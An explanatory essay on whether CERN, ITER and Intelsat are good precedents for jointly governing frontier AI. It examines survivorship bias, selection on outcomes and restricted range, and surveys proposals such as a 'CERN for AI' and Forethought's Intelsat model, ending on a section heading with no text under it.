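# Survivorship bias in citing CERN, ITER and Intelsat as models for governing frontier AI

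## What are CERN, ITER and Intelsat, and what is survivorship bias?

CERN, ITER and Intelsat are international consortia, organisations that several states fund and govern together to build or run something. CERN runs particle accelerators, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor, and Intelsat set up a global network of communications satellites. Several writers propose that states jointly develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They cite these organisations as evidence that states could agree to do so, or as models for how to do it. One objection is that this use of history suffers from survivorship bias, the error of drawing a conclusion from cases that succeeded or lasted without considering the failures.

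### The three consortia

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory at Geneva. It builds and operates accelerators, which drive particles to very high energies so that physicists can study what matter is made of. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, among them France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, according to CERN's *Our Member States*, but membership has grown to 25 states, most recently with Slovenia in 2025. Another 11 states are associate members, according to CERN's *Our Stakeholders*. The members fund the laboratory, each contributing a share based on its national income under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for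 Nuclear Research* (1953). CERN's *2026 Annual Contributions* puts the members' total at about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 20.4 percent, the United Kingdom 15.1 percent, France 13.0 percent and Estonia 0.17 percent.

ITER is a fusion experiment under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Its central machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. Running the machine may take a further 300 megawatts of electricity, and ITER will generate none, since its purpose is to show that fusion power is feasible. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint project to US President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November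 1985. ITER's *History* describes the two decades of design work and negotiation that followed before China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the ITER Agreement on 21 November 2006. The organisation came into legal existence on 24 October 2007. The European Union bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 percent each, but they provide nine-tenths of this as finished components, systems and buildings rather than money. In return, every member gets all of the scientific results and intellectual property. Progress has been slow. The builders once expected a first plasma, a brief test of the machine, in 2018, but by the end of July 2026 they had six of the chamber's nine sections in place. Under the schedule that ITER (2024) announced, research will start in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, two heavy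 forms of hydrogen, in 2039.

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and managed satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat in 1964. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Member states put in capital and paid for what they used. In exchange, they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. At first, COMSAT, a private company that the US Congress had created in 1962, handled day-to-day management.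 Telecommunications carriers owned half of COMSAT's shares and the general public owned the other half. COMSAT hired outside firms, by competition, to develop the hardware. Permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. From the 1970s Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems, then from regional ones and fibre-optic cables, and in 2001 it became a private company.

The three organisations have rather different memberships. ITER includes the United States, Russia and China. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes Russia's continued participation, despite European Union sanctions, as a dilemma for Brussels now that fusion has become a strategic priority. None of those three powers is a member or associate member of CERN. Intelsat began among the United States and its allies, and the Soviet Union launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971.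 So a writer who cites these examples of "international cooperation" may mean cooperation among friends or among rivals, but only ITER offers much support for cooperation among rivals.

### Survivorship bias and Wald's bombers

The average return of all the mutual funds now on the market is distorted by survivorship bias. It leaves out the funds that did badly and closed or merged into others, so it overstates the industry's returns. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives this example and a second one about student debt. Borrowing to attend college looks like a better decision than it is if we look at the salaries of graduates and ignore the people who borrowed and never graduated.

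The standard illustration, though, is a story about bombers. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which answered technical questions for the armed forces. As people usually tell it, officers examined the bombers that came back from combat and proposed adding armour where they had the most holes. Plus Magazine's *Maths minute* puts those holes in the wings and tail; other versions put them in the fuselage. Wald pointed out that the officers were looking only at planes that had made it home. If those planes had few holes around the engines, it was probably because planes hit there had crashed, so the armour should go where the returning planes had the least damage.

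The story is less certain than its fame suggests. The mathematician Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared it with the surviving record and found very little evidence for its best parts. The record consists mainly of eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). Only one of them deals with the vulnerability of different parts of a plane, and Wald does not advise the military on where to put armour in any of them. The core of the story is still sound. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, recalled in 1980 that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had reasoned from good evidence that hits fell evenly over the aircraft. Casselman conceded in a postscript that his indignation had been overblown. Analysts later used Wald's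 methods on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

Most of the memoranda concern a related problem that shows more precisely how to correct for missing cases. In an example that Casselman works through, 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one hit, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Someone who saw only the returning planes would count 60 damaged ones and might conclude that a hit does not bring a plane down.

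Wald assumed that enemy fire, and not mechanical failure, accounted for all 20 missing planes. In that case 80 planes took hits and only 60 of them survived. To find out how dangerous a single hit was, suppose further that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit it takes. Its chance of surviving two hits is then q², of surviving three q³, and so on. The 20 planes that came back with two holes must be what remained of a larger group, 20/q² planes, that would have carried exactly two holes if the shells had been harmless. The same reasoning applies to every other row, and the groups together must add up to the 80 planes that took hits:

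32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is a q of about 0.85. Each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down, a figure that nobody could have read off the planes on the airfield. (Wald went on to drop the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous, and worked out upper and lower bounds instead.)

Wald needed the number of planes that took off and an assumption about why the missing ones were lost, neither of which he could get from the surviving planes. If engine trouble had caused half the losses, his estimate of the danger from a hit would have been lower.

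### The objection to the three precedents

CERN, ITER and Intelsat are joint projects that states agreed to create. Citing only these successes leaves out the projects that states proposed but never agreed on, such as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It also leaves out any that governments thought too hopeless to propose. The objection is that these consortia could form because their technologies were scientifically or commercially valuable but not militarily decisive, so their success is weak evidence of whether states would share a technology that may be militarily decisive.

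No published text seems to make that whole argument under the name of survivorship bias. Different writers have made different parts of it, and the label is a convenient name for the combined argument. But it fits less well than it first appears, because Wald's example relied heavily on knowing that 400 aircraft took off, and nobody has a count of the joint projects that were started.

A technology is militarily decisive if sole possession of it would let a state defeat or coerce its rivals. Plenty of equipment that armed forces value does not come close to meeting this standard. A dual-use technology only needs to have both civilian and military uses. Communications satellites were dual-use because telephone companies wanted them for traffic across oceans and armies wanted them for contact with remote places. Showing that a consortium's technology had some military use is therefore not enough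 to answer the objection. A defender of the precedents has to show that the stakes were high enough for governments to fear what a rival might do with sole control, even if those fears were mistaken, because governments negotiate based on what they expect a technology to do.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems at any given time, whatever they can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a fixed threshold, defined as AI that matches capable humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Forethought sets the threshold slightly higher, at the level of the most capable humans. The distinction matters because a proposal for a joint project may concern systems that already exist or systems that nobody has yet built, and the military stakes may differ between the two. Forethought accepts that AGI's military applications, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations,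 drone control and weapons research, will matter more than those of communications satellites did, but it still thinks a consortium with limited membership is feasible.

### Feasibility, design and desirability

People who argue about these precedents are often answering different questions. One is whether states would agree to a joint AI project. Citing a consortium as evidence that they could is a feasibility claim. Forethought makes one when it calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project to build a commercially and strategically important technology. The survivorship objection is aimed at feasibility claims because they treat agreement about one technology as a reason to expect agreement about another.

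A precedent can also support a separate claim about design, meaning how states should run such a project if they agreed to it. The three consortia offer quite different designs. At CERN each member state has one vote in the governing Council. Under the ITER Agreement, which appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), votes are weighted by what each member contributes, but the largest decisions, such as a change in how members split the cost, require unanimity. Intelsat weighted votes by how much each member used the system. One could borrow any of these arrangements for an AI project without believing that the history of fusion or satellites makes such a project likely. A design claim may still fail for other reasons. For example, members who accept a majority vote on the budget of a physics laboratory might not accept one on a matter of national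 survival.

Survivorship bias has no bearing on whether a joint AI project would be desirable. Governments could reject an excellent project, or agree on a bad one within two years, which is how long the Intelsat negotiations took. A joint project might reduce racing between states, or it might concentrate a dangerous amount of power in one organisation, and reasonable people disagree about which effect would be larger. Forethought also leaves the question open, and does not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach to governing AGI.

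## Who proposes these consortia as models for AI, and why did they choose them?

Writers on AI cite CERN more readily than any other precedent. They tend to list ITER beside it, and Forethought calls Intelsat an under-discussed alternative. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to his *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, and by 2023 he favoured a CERN for AI safety. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has promoted the idea since 2018. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure, and for research and development at the stage before companies compete.

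In March 2024 the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. In July Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does.

*CERN for AI*, an overview of the idea, opens with a scientist admitting that they envy the physicists at CERN, who have "thousands of scientists and billions of dollars of funding". Training the largest AI models became too expensive for universities some time ago, and academic researchers have no comparable resources of their own.

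### One name, several projects

People who call for a CERN for AI want different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the name, according to a comment on the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The commenter wrote this second-hand summary with the AI model Claude, so its details may be imprecise. According to the summary, some people want a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial AI companies. Others want an international institute that tests models for safety, or a way for Europe to keep up in computing power. The rest want a joint project to build frontier models.

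The survivorship objection is strongest against the joint project to build frontier models, because its members would have to share the technology itself. European governments could pay for a large computing centre without an agreement between rival powers, and an institute that only tested models would require much less of its members. The commenter considers a new European laboratory the "politically live default" and expects it to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies. In the commenter's experience, almost nobody argues openly for the most ambitious version, in which the leading companies would pause and merge their efforts.

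Others have complained that the comparison is vague. Wright's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, a project for a 2023 course on AI governance, found it unclear whether some proposals aimed at safer AI or more capable AI. Wright also warned that the comparison could lead people to think, wrongly, that they know how to set up such an organisation. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* similarly argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what CERN's name implies.

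Besides using these precedents to support feasibility claims and design claims, people also use them as slogans. A speaker who uses CERN as a slogan borrows its name to convey scale or international goodwill, and infers nothing from how CERN came about or how its members run it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, used it this way when he said that "we'll need a CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research". He stated a purpose, but offered no argument from CERN's history that governments would agree to it.

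Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, gives far more detail in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, but relies almost as little on the precedent. He describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow. Its members would build highly secure chips and data centres and agree on a safety plan before developing AI well beyond human ability and distributing versions of it around the world. He takes from CERN only the general idea of countries building expensive scientific instruments and managing them together. He is not sure he wants to keep the name, and only slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI".

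Brundage's steps start from the premise that several major companies and governments intend to go ahead, which he admits is "a big assumption". He does not offer CERN as proof that states would agree, either. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. Objecting to CERN as evidence of feasibility therefore does little to weaken his plan, which needs other evidence that it is feasible in any case.

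### Precedents as evidence that states could agree

Reddel and Pataki (2024), researchers at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, make the plainest claim that CERN shows such a project is feasible. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* argues that the European Union needs large cross-border investments to catch up with the United States and China, and adds that, fortunately, "there is a precedent". This is a fairly modest inference, since many of the governments they have in mind already belong to CERN and have paid for it for decades. To build a European AI laboratory, those governments would repeat what they have done before for a different technology, and no rival power would have to join.

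*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for a wider group of countries. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and several work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with considerable AI resources that cannot match the United States or China on their own. Its summary names CERN and Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer, as precedents for a partnership among these countries.

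Abecassis and colleagues rely little on CERN and Airbus, though, and argue mostly from resources. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders, and the bridge powers could pool their computing centres and share the cost of preparing data. This is an argument that the partnership could build a competitive model if it existed. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to form it because they share an interest in sovereignty.

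The Forethought report, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, relies much more on its precedent. It calls Intelsat a proof of concept and argues that a multilateral project can serve the United States and its allies better than an American project alone. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system by itself but chose to bring in other countries. That makes Intelsat a more demanding test of feasibility than CERN, where no single European member could dominate. CERN's example of weaker states pooling their efforts does not help much if the leading country in AI prefers to go it alone.

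### Precedents as patterns for an institution

MacAskill and Hadshar also make design claims that are more specific than anything in the CERN literature described so far. They suggest that an AI project could weight votes so that the United States keeps primary control, while important decisions need some support from its allies. Under Intelsat's first agreements, the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions required a further 12.5 percent from other members. They also recommend that a small group of allies begin with interim agreements and postpone the harder questions. They think this approach is one reason the Intelsat negotiations moved so fast.

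The claims about CERN's design concern its independence and funding. Science|Business lists six attributes that CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, considers responsible for CERN's success. An international treaty gives the laboratory political legitimacy and financial stability, and it secures funding beyond the usual political cycle, sometimes by decades. The funding is entirely public, and neither industry nor any single country directs the laboratory. Each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. Freedom from national direction would be the hardest attribute to preserve if military stakes were high, since a government that feared for its security would presumably want some control over the laboratory's work.

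The Centre for Future Generations has developed the most detailed plan for an institution, and that plan departs somewhat from CERN's model. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates that a European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), sets out an institutional blueprint and warns that the research structure cannot simply copy CERN's. It draws instead on agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency, which give programme managers wide freedom to back risky projects. In a later submission on the European Union's plans, the Centre combines this approach with a central site that has its own computers and research teams, and with a network of outside researchers.

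The proposal therefore keeps only a shared site and a great deal of public money from CERN. Its way of managing research comes from a defence agency, which is odd for a proposal named after a civilian physics laboratory. But the borrowing is based on what AI research needs, which is a sensible way to use precedents for design.

### The reasons the authors give

People who cite a precedent usually give a reason for choosing it, most often cost. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, group CERN, ITER and the International Space Station together because all three have fixed costs that individual universities and even some countries cannot afford. They consider a shared AI facility that could supply computing power to any large research project, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or concentrate on understanding and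 controlling AI systems.

Belfield, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, explains the reasoning in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Past a certain point, physicists could make progress only with larger accelerators. These became too expensive for individual research groups, then for universities, then for small European countries, so the remaining option was to pool funds. Frontier AI has a similar cost structure because developers must pay for an enormous cluster of chips before they have a model to use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion.

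Cost is a good reason to look at CERN, but it cannot fully explain a list made up of a physics laboratory, a fusion reactor and a space station. Fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines are also too expensive for most countries to develop alone, and allies have shared the cost of some of them. Someone who chose precedents on cost alone would have come across military projects too.

MacAskill and Hadshar chose Intelsat because it was commercial. Earlier writers had usually treated the Manhattan Project or CERN as the closest analogue, but MacAskill and Hadshar thought neither fitted well, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes and less for military or scientific ones. Looking for a mostly commercial technology rules out weapons. They also wanted a model that would appeal to Americans, because they thought no international project was feasible without the United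 States.

Brundage chose CERN for its civilian purpose, and describes a CERN for AI as a project run "for civilian rather than military purposes". He means this as a condition the project should meet, not a prediction that AI will have no military importance. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, admires CERN's scale and also its peaceful spirit, and recommends it as a model for international research on AI safety.

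### Did low military stakes drive the choice?

Most of these authors think the stakes of AI are very high and say so. Their writing gives little support to the suspicion that they deliberately picked harmless technologies because a precedent from the history of weapons would have ruined their case.

Brundage wants the project to protect its models at the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND. He fears that someone could otherwise take over the project and, through it, "possibly even the world". He wants the US National Security Agency to test the project's defences by attacking them regularly, but worries that this could give the national security state too much control. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries without frontier AI may face cyber operations that make their conventional defences obsolete. Juijn and colleagues include cyberwarfare and strategic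 autonomy among their reasons for a European laboratory, and others at the Centre propose tiered access to protect sensitive research.

MacAskill and Hadshar make strategic importance part of their argument, claiming that the United States chose an international satellite system because satellites mattered strategically, "and not in spite of it". They also discuss AGI's military applications at length and narrow the membership because of them, so they were probably not trying to hide the difference in stakes.

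Belfield provides the most telling evidence, because he replaces CERN with a different precedent. He explains why the comparison with CERN is attractive, but identifies "a serious disanalogy": CERN, ITER and the space station are mainly scientific projects without significant dual-use implications. Frontier AI has much greater consequences for security, and the risk of espionage is very high, so he considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He instead proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 combat aircraft.

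In that programme, the United States leads and partners such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway share the costs. The partners are divided into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, which contracts their firms may bid for and how soon they get aircraft. Belfield acknowledges the programme's notorious delays and cost overruns. He also lists Intelsat among his alternatives, as a civilian project that was still dual-use, so he does not regard all three consortia as equally remote from security.

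Belfield's approach is close to what an author who took the survivorship objection seriously should do. He noticed that his cases differed from AI in an important way, looked for a closer case, and ended up with a smaller set of partners. He also did not treat the new precedent as proof. He ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties, and the allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

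The F-35 is also a limited comparison, because it is an advanced weapon but not a militarily decisive one. Belfield has moved from projects with little military value to one with a great deal, but frontier AI might have even more.

Knowledge of CERN's origins does not seem to put supporters off. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, wants to help create a CERN for AI, yet he calls the original "an outlier in diplomatic success" and argues that American security interests helped to bring it about. He describes his account as close to propaganda, and he put about 20 hours of research into it, so it is weak evidence about the 1950s. But it does show that an advocate can cite CERN as a model while regarding it as exceptional and entangled with security.

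A more mundane explanation for CERN's popularity is that it suits the audience. According to the comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, people who work on AI safety and international coordination prefer to talk about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, while CERN comes up more in European industrial policy, where it has more money and political support behind it. The post itself adds that a call to build something together is more attractive than a call to ban something. If that is right, many speakers chose CERN because European politicians already admire it, and gave little thought to military stakes.

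### The parallel literature on nuclear weapons

People who study AI governance do consider weapons, which weakens the suspicion. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. Some deal with the early years of the bomb, and others with deterrence and strategy. Another group uses nuclear agreements and agencies as models for international institutions, and the most recent group applies the safety regulation of nuclear power, among other industries, to AI companies.

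Much of this work is about failure. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues studied the Baruch Plan and concluded that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Ord, also in the review, examined how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that secrecy would not give AI developers much extra time to work on safety. Several others criticise the idea of an IAEA for AI, arguing that the agency has trouble with enforcement or that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz considers such cautionary lessons one of the main uses of the analogy. She says it also supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

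Some of these authors acknowledge the weakness of their method. Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts to bring atomic energy under international control, warn that they are reasoning from a single case and that the historical record may be biased. These concerns are closely related to survivorship bias.

Hatz's review cannot show how common this caution is. She searched for works that draw on nuclear history and included only those that did, so her figure of 43 does not give a proportion of the wider literature. She notes that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, but she relies on other people's surveys for this. Her search terms also included "CERN", so her nuclear category covers a physics laboratory as well as nuclear weapons. The review does rule out the claim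 that the field as a whole has looked only at technologies with low military stakes.

The suspicion has some basis, however, because writers mostly cite nuclear weapons as the precedent when they want to inspect or restrict AI, and CERN or Intelsat when they want countries to build it together. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a page about a research project, pairs an IAEA-like monitoring agency, backed by restrictions on chip imports, with a CERN-like facility that would carry out all frontier training runs. Hassabis has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor AI and an equivalent of CERN to build it.

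Abecassis and colleagues use historical examples differently in their memo. They cite CERN and Airbus as cases of countries building something together. They cite nuclear technology as a case of states restricting international transfers for security reasons, and use it to argue that the leading AI powers will not share their best models. Hatz, who co-wrote the memo, knew the history of failed nuclear proposals in detail.

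The Baruch Plan is the closest nuclear counterpart to a joint AI project, but the proposals for a CERN or an Intelsat for AI do not build on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues are an exception in Hatz's review. They deliberately revive the idea of international control, though they admit that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

The stated reasons don't reveal what anyone privately had in mind, because authors publish the reasons they are willing to defend and seldom list the cases they considered and dropped. Readers can check how they responded to the difference in stakes, and that record is fairly good. Belfield replaced his precedent, and MacAskill and Hadshar narrowed the membership of the body they proposed. Abecassis and colleagues did neither, but they had relied on CERN for very little to begin with.

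The objection does not assume bad motives. In the story about Wald, the officers who counted holes in the aircraft that had returned were not trying to mislead anyone. Similarly, an author who looks in good faith for projects that were civilian, or mainly commercial, will tend to collect technologies with low military stakes. The result is a restricted range, meaning that the cases all share one level of the factor in dispute.

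## How does the survivorship objection work, and how strong is it?

People tend to use "survivorship bias" for three different problems with a list of precedents. Whoever drew up the list may have overlooked the failures, which is the only one of the three that is strictly survivorship bias. They may have picked cases because those cases succeeded, and then taken whatever the cases share as the reason for the success. Or every case may have had low military stakes, so the list can't show what happens when those stakes are high. This third problem weakens CERN, ITER and Intelsat as precedents the most, and it would do so even if nobody had overlooked any failures.

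### Forgotten failures

Anyone who judged the durability of international cooperation by CERN, now in its eighth decade, would be too optimistic. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. (The count covers bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.) Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades of their founding. Governments ended most of them on purpose, by dissolving them, merging them or setting up a successor, but 48 lapsed into inactivity.

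For a body like CERN, though, the correction for survivorship bias is fairly small. Technical and scientific organisations were among the least likely to end, and when one did, another body often carried on its work. Security organisations had the highest death rate, although the difference is statistically significant only if an organisation with a successor counts as a survivor. Governments also dissolve major organisations much less often than minor ones, according to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, which found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

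The First World War was a hard test for the early organisations. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 had gone by 1929. Those that lasted longest were mostly bodies like the Universal Postal Union, which had great practical value and little bearing on the balance of power. This fits the objection rather well. But the commissions that controlled shipping on the Rhine and the Danube also survived, although governments cared a great deal about both rivers. The victors kept the commissions but changed their membership, expelling Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the one on the Danube.

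These figures measure how long organisations last, but a feasibility claim is about whether states would create one at all. All 561 organisations had already got past the negotiating stage, where the Baruch Plan failed. CERN, ITER and Intelsat are survivors in the same sense, because their founders finished negotiating. Durability is not the main reason to cite them, since Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and ITER has yet to run an experiment.

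### Selection on the outcome

Scholars trying to explain rapid growth in developing countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had suppressed or co-opted their trade unions while growing rapidly, and many of the scholars concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, pointed out that they did not know whether the unsuccessful countries had controlled labour too.

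Geddes checked whether tighter labour control went with faster growth by scoring developing countries from 1 to 4 on how tightly they controlled labour, and comparing the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared across the wider group. Labour control accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed unions as often as those in fast-growing ones. Geddes added that such a simple test could not prove the theory false, because other factors might be hiding a real effect.

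People can make this mistake without looking at the outcome. When Geddes restricted the comparison to East Asia, labour control seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation. Specialists in East Asia don't choose the region for its growth rate, but its economies grew by 5.2 percent a year on average, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growth. Looking for precedents among the world's international laboratories is much the same, because it leaves out the proposals that failed and never became laboratories.

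This error mostly affects explanations of why a consortium worked, so it is a bigger problem for design claims than the rest of the survivorship objection. Testing whether the six features that CLAIRE credits for CERN's success matter would require looking at consortia that had them and failed, or lacked them and succeeded. In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), King, Keohane and Verba imagine a researcher with three case studies of countries that built a weapons system together, and seven plausible reasons for their success. However well the researcher describes the three cases, they can't show which of the seven reasons mattered. CLAIRE's explanation has the same problem, because it draws six reasons from CERN alone.

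Studying only successes also tends to make a real cause look weaker than it is. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate this with a made-up set of cases in which each extra unit of a cause raises the outcome by 0.77. When they drop every case scoring below 120 out of 200 on the outcome, the apparent effect falls to 0.18. Most of the remaining cases with little of the cause reached 120 because something else raised their scores. If military stakes make agreement harder, a study of successful consortia alone would probably understate how much harder.

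If causes work differently in different settings, Collier and Mahoney would accept some bias and study a narrower set of similar cases rather than compare more widely. An advocate of the precedents could use this to argue against pooling fusion reactors with decisive weapons. Agreement on a reactor may depend mainly on cost, while agreement on a weapon may depend mainly on fear and on whether each side can check what the other is doing. But an advocate who makes this argument can no longer use CERN as evidence about decisive technology.

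### Restricted range

Suppose a historian found every failed proposal for a joint laboratory, reactor or satellite network since 1945 and compared them all with the successes. The comparison would be free of survivorship bias and would give a sound estimate of how often states agree to share technologies of that kind, but it would still contain no evidence about militarily decisive technologies.

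The restricted range limits how far the conclusion extends, but it is not strictly a bias. King, Keohane and Verba explain that researchers who choose cases by the level of a cause, without regard to the outcome, can still get an accurate estimate from them. A sample of low-stakes projects can therefore support conclusions about low-stakes projects, but it is an error to apply those conclusions to projects with much higher stakes.

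King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, describe the same problem in statistical work. If a "what if" question lies too far from the available data, the answer depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions rather than on evidence. Standard methods take those assumptions for granted, so the researcher may not notice. The inference from CERN to a joint AGI project among rivals likewise depends on the assumption that military stakes make little difference, and CERN provides no evidence for that assumption.

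Some proposals require more extrapolation than others. The European laboratory that Reddel and Pataki want requires little extrapolation from CERN, and the objection barely weakens the case for it unless the governments involved come to think that its work could threaten them. An agreement among the United States, China and Russia to build AGI together would require about as much extrapolation as any proposal so far.

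### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that states had attempted 20 joint technology projects, with the results below. The numbers are invented.

| Military stakes | Attempted | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Decisive | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| All projects | 20 | 10 | 50% |

An author who has no theory about military stakes, and no wish to mislead anyone, picks three of the ten successes at random to serve as precedents. The chance that all three had low stakes is

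9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 70%

So random selection would produce a list like CERN, ITER and Intelsat seven times in ten. The actual selection was not random, and looking for civilian or commercial projects would make such a list even more likely.

The same table shows how much each error contributes. A reader who has heard only of successes might suppose that joint projects always succeed. Finding the three failures among the low-stakes projects would correct the survivorship bias and lower the estimate to 75 percent. But that is still six times too high for a decisive technology, which the reader would discover only by looking at the other eight projects. Of the full error of 87.5 percentage points, the forgotten failures account for 25 and the restricted range for 62.5. Other numbers would divide the error differently, but the restricted range will account for most of it whenever low-stakes projects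 usually succeed and decisive ones usually fail.

Critics can also draw the wrong conclusion from a list of successes. If states had attempted only one decisive project and it had succeeded, there would still be nine low-stakes successes and one decisive success. Three successes drawn at random would still all have low stakes 70 percent of the time. Critics therefore can't tell from successes alone whether states refuse to share a technology or have hardly ever tried to share it. To find out, they need to know about the failures as much as advocates do.

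### How much CERN's success should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Take the belief that rival states can agree to share a militarily decisive technology, and suppose that someone gives it a 10 percent chance of being true before considering CERN. If it is true, CERN's success was to be expected, so put the chance of that success at 80 percent. But if it is false, CERN's success was still to be expected, because European governments had good reasons to share the cost of an accelerator whether or not rivals can share weapons. Put that chance at 75 percent. These figures are invented as well. The revised probability is

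(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.75) = 0.080 / 0.755 ≈ 10.6%

The CERN example changes the belief by about half a percentage point. Adding ITER and Intelsat on the same terms, and treating the three as independent, brings it to 11.9 percent. That figure is probably too high, because governments that have seen one consortium work may find the next one easier to join.

This calculation depends only on the ratio between the two chances, so CERN's discoveries and budget make no difference to it. The ratio of 80 to 75 is close to even. For the same reason, CERN's failure would have lowered the belief only to about 8 percent. A precedent with the right stakes, such as rivals sharing a decisive technology, would be much stronger evidence. If that event were 30 percent likely when such sharing is feasible and 3 percent likely when it is not, observing it would raise the belief from 10 percent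 to 53 percent.

An advocate can reasonably dispute the 75 percent. If the founding governments saw nuclear physics as close to weapons research, CERN might have had only a 40 percent chance of success in a world where rivals can't share decisive technology. Its success would then raise the belief that rivals can share such technology to 18 percent, a useful increase. CERN's value as a precedent therefore depends much more on what its founders thought its work could be used for than on how well it has done since.

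### Spending as a sign of stakes

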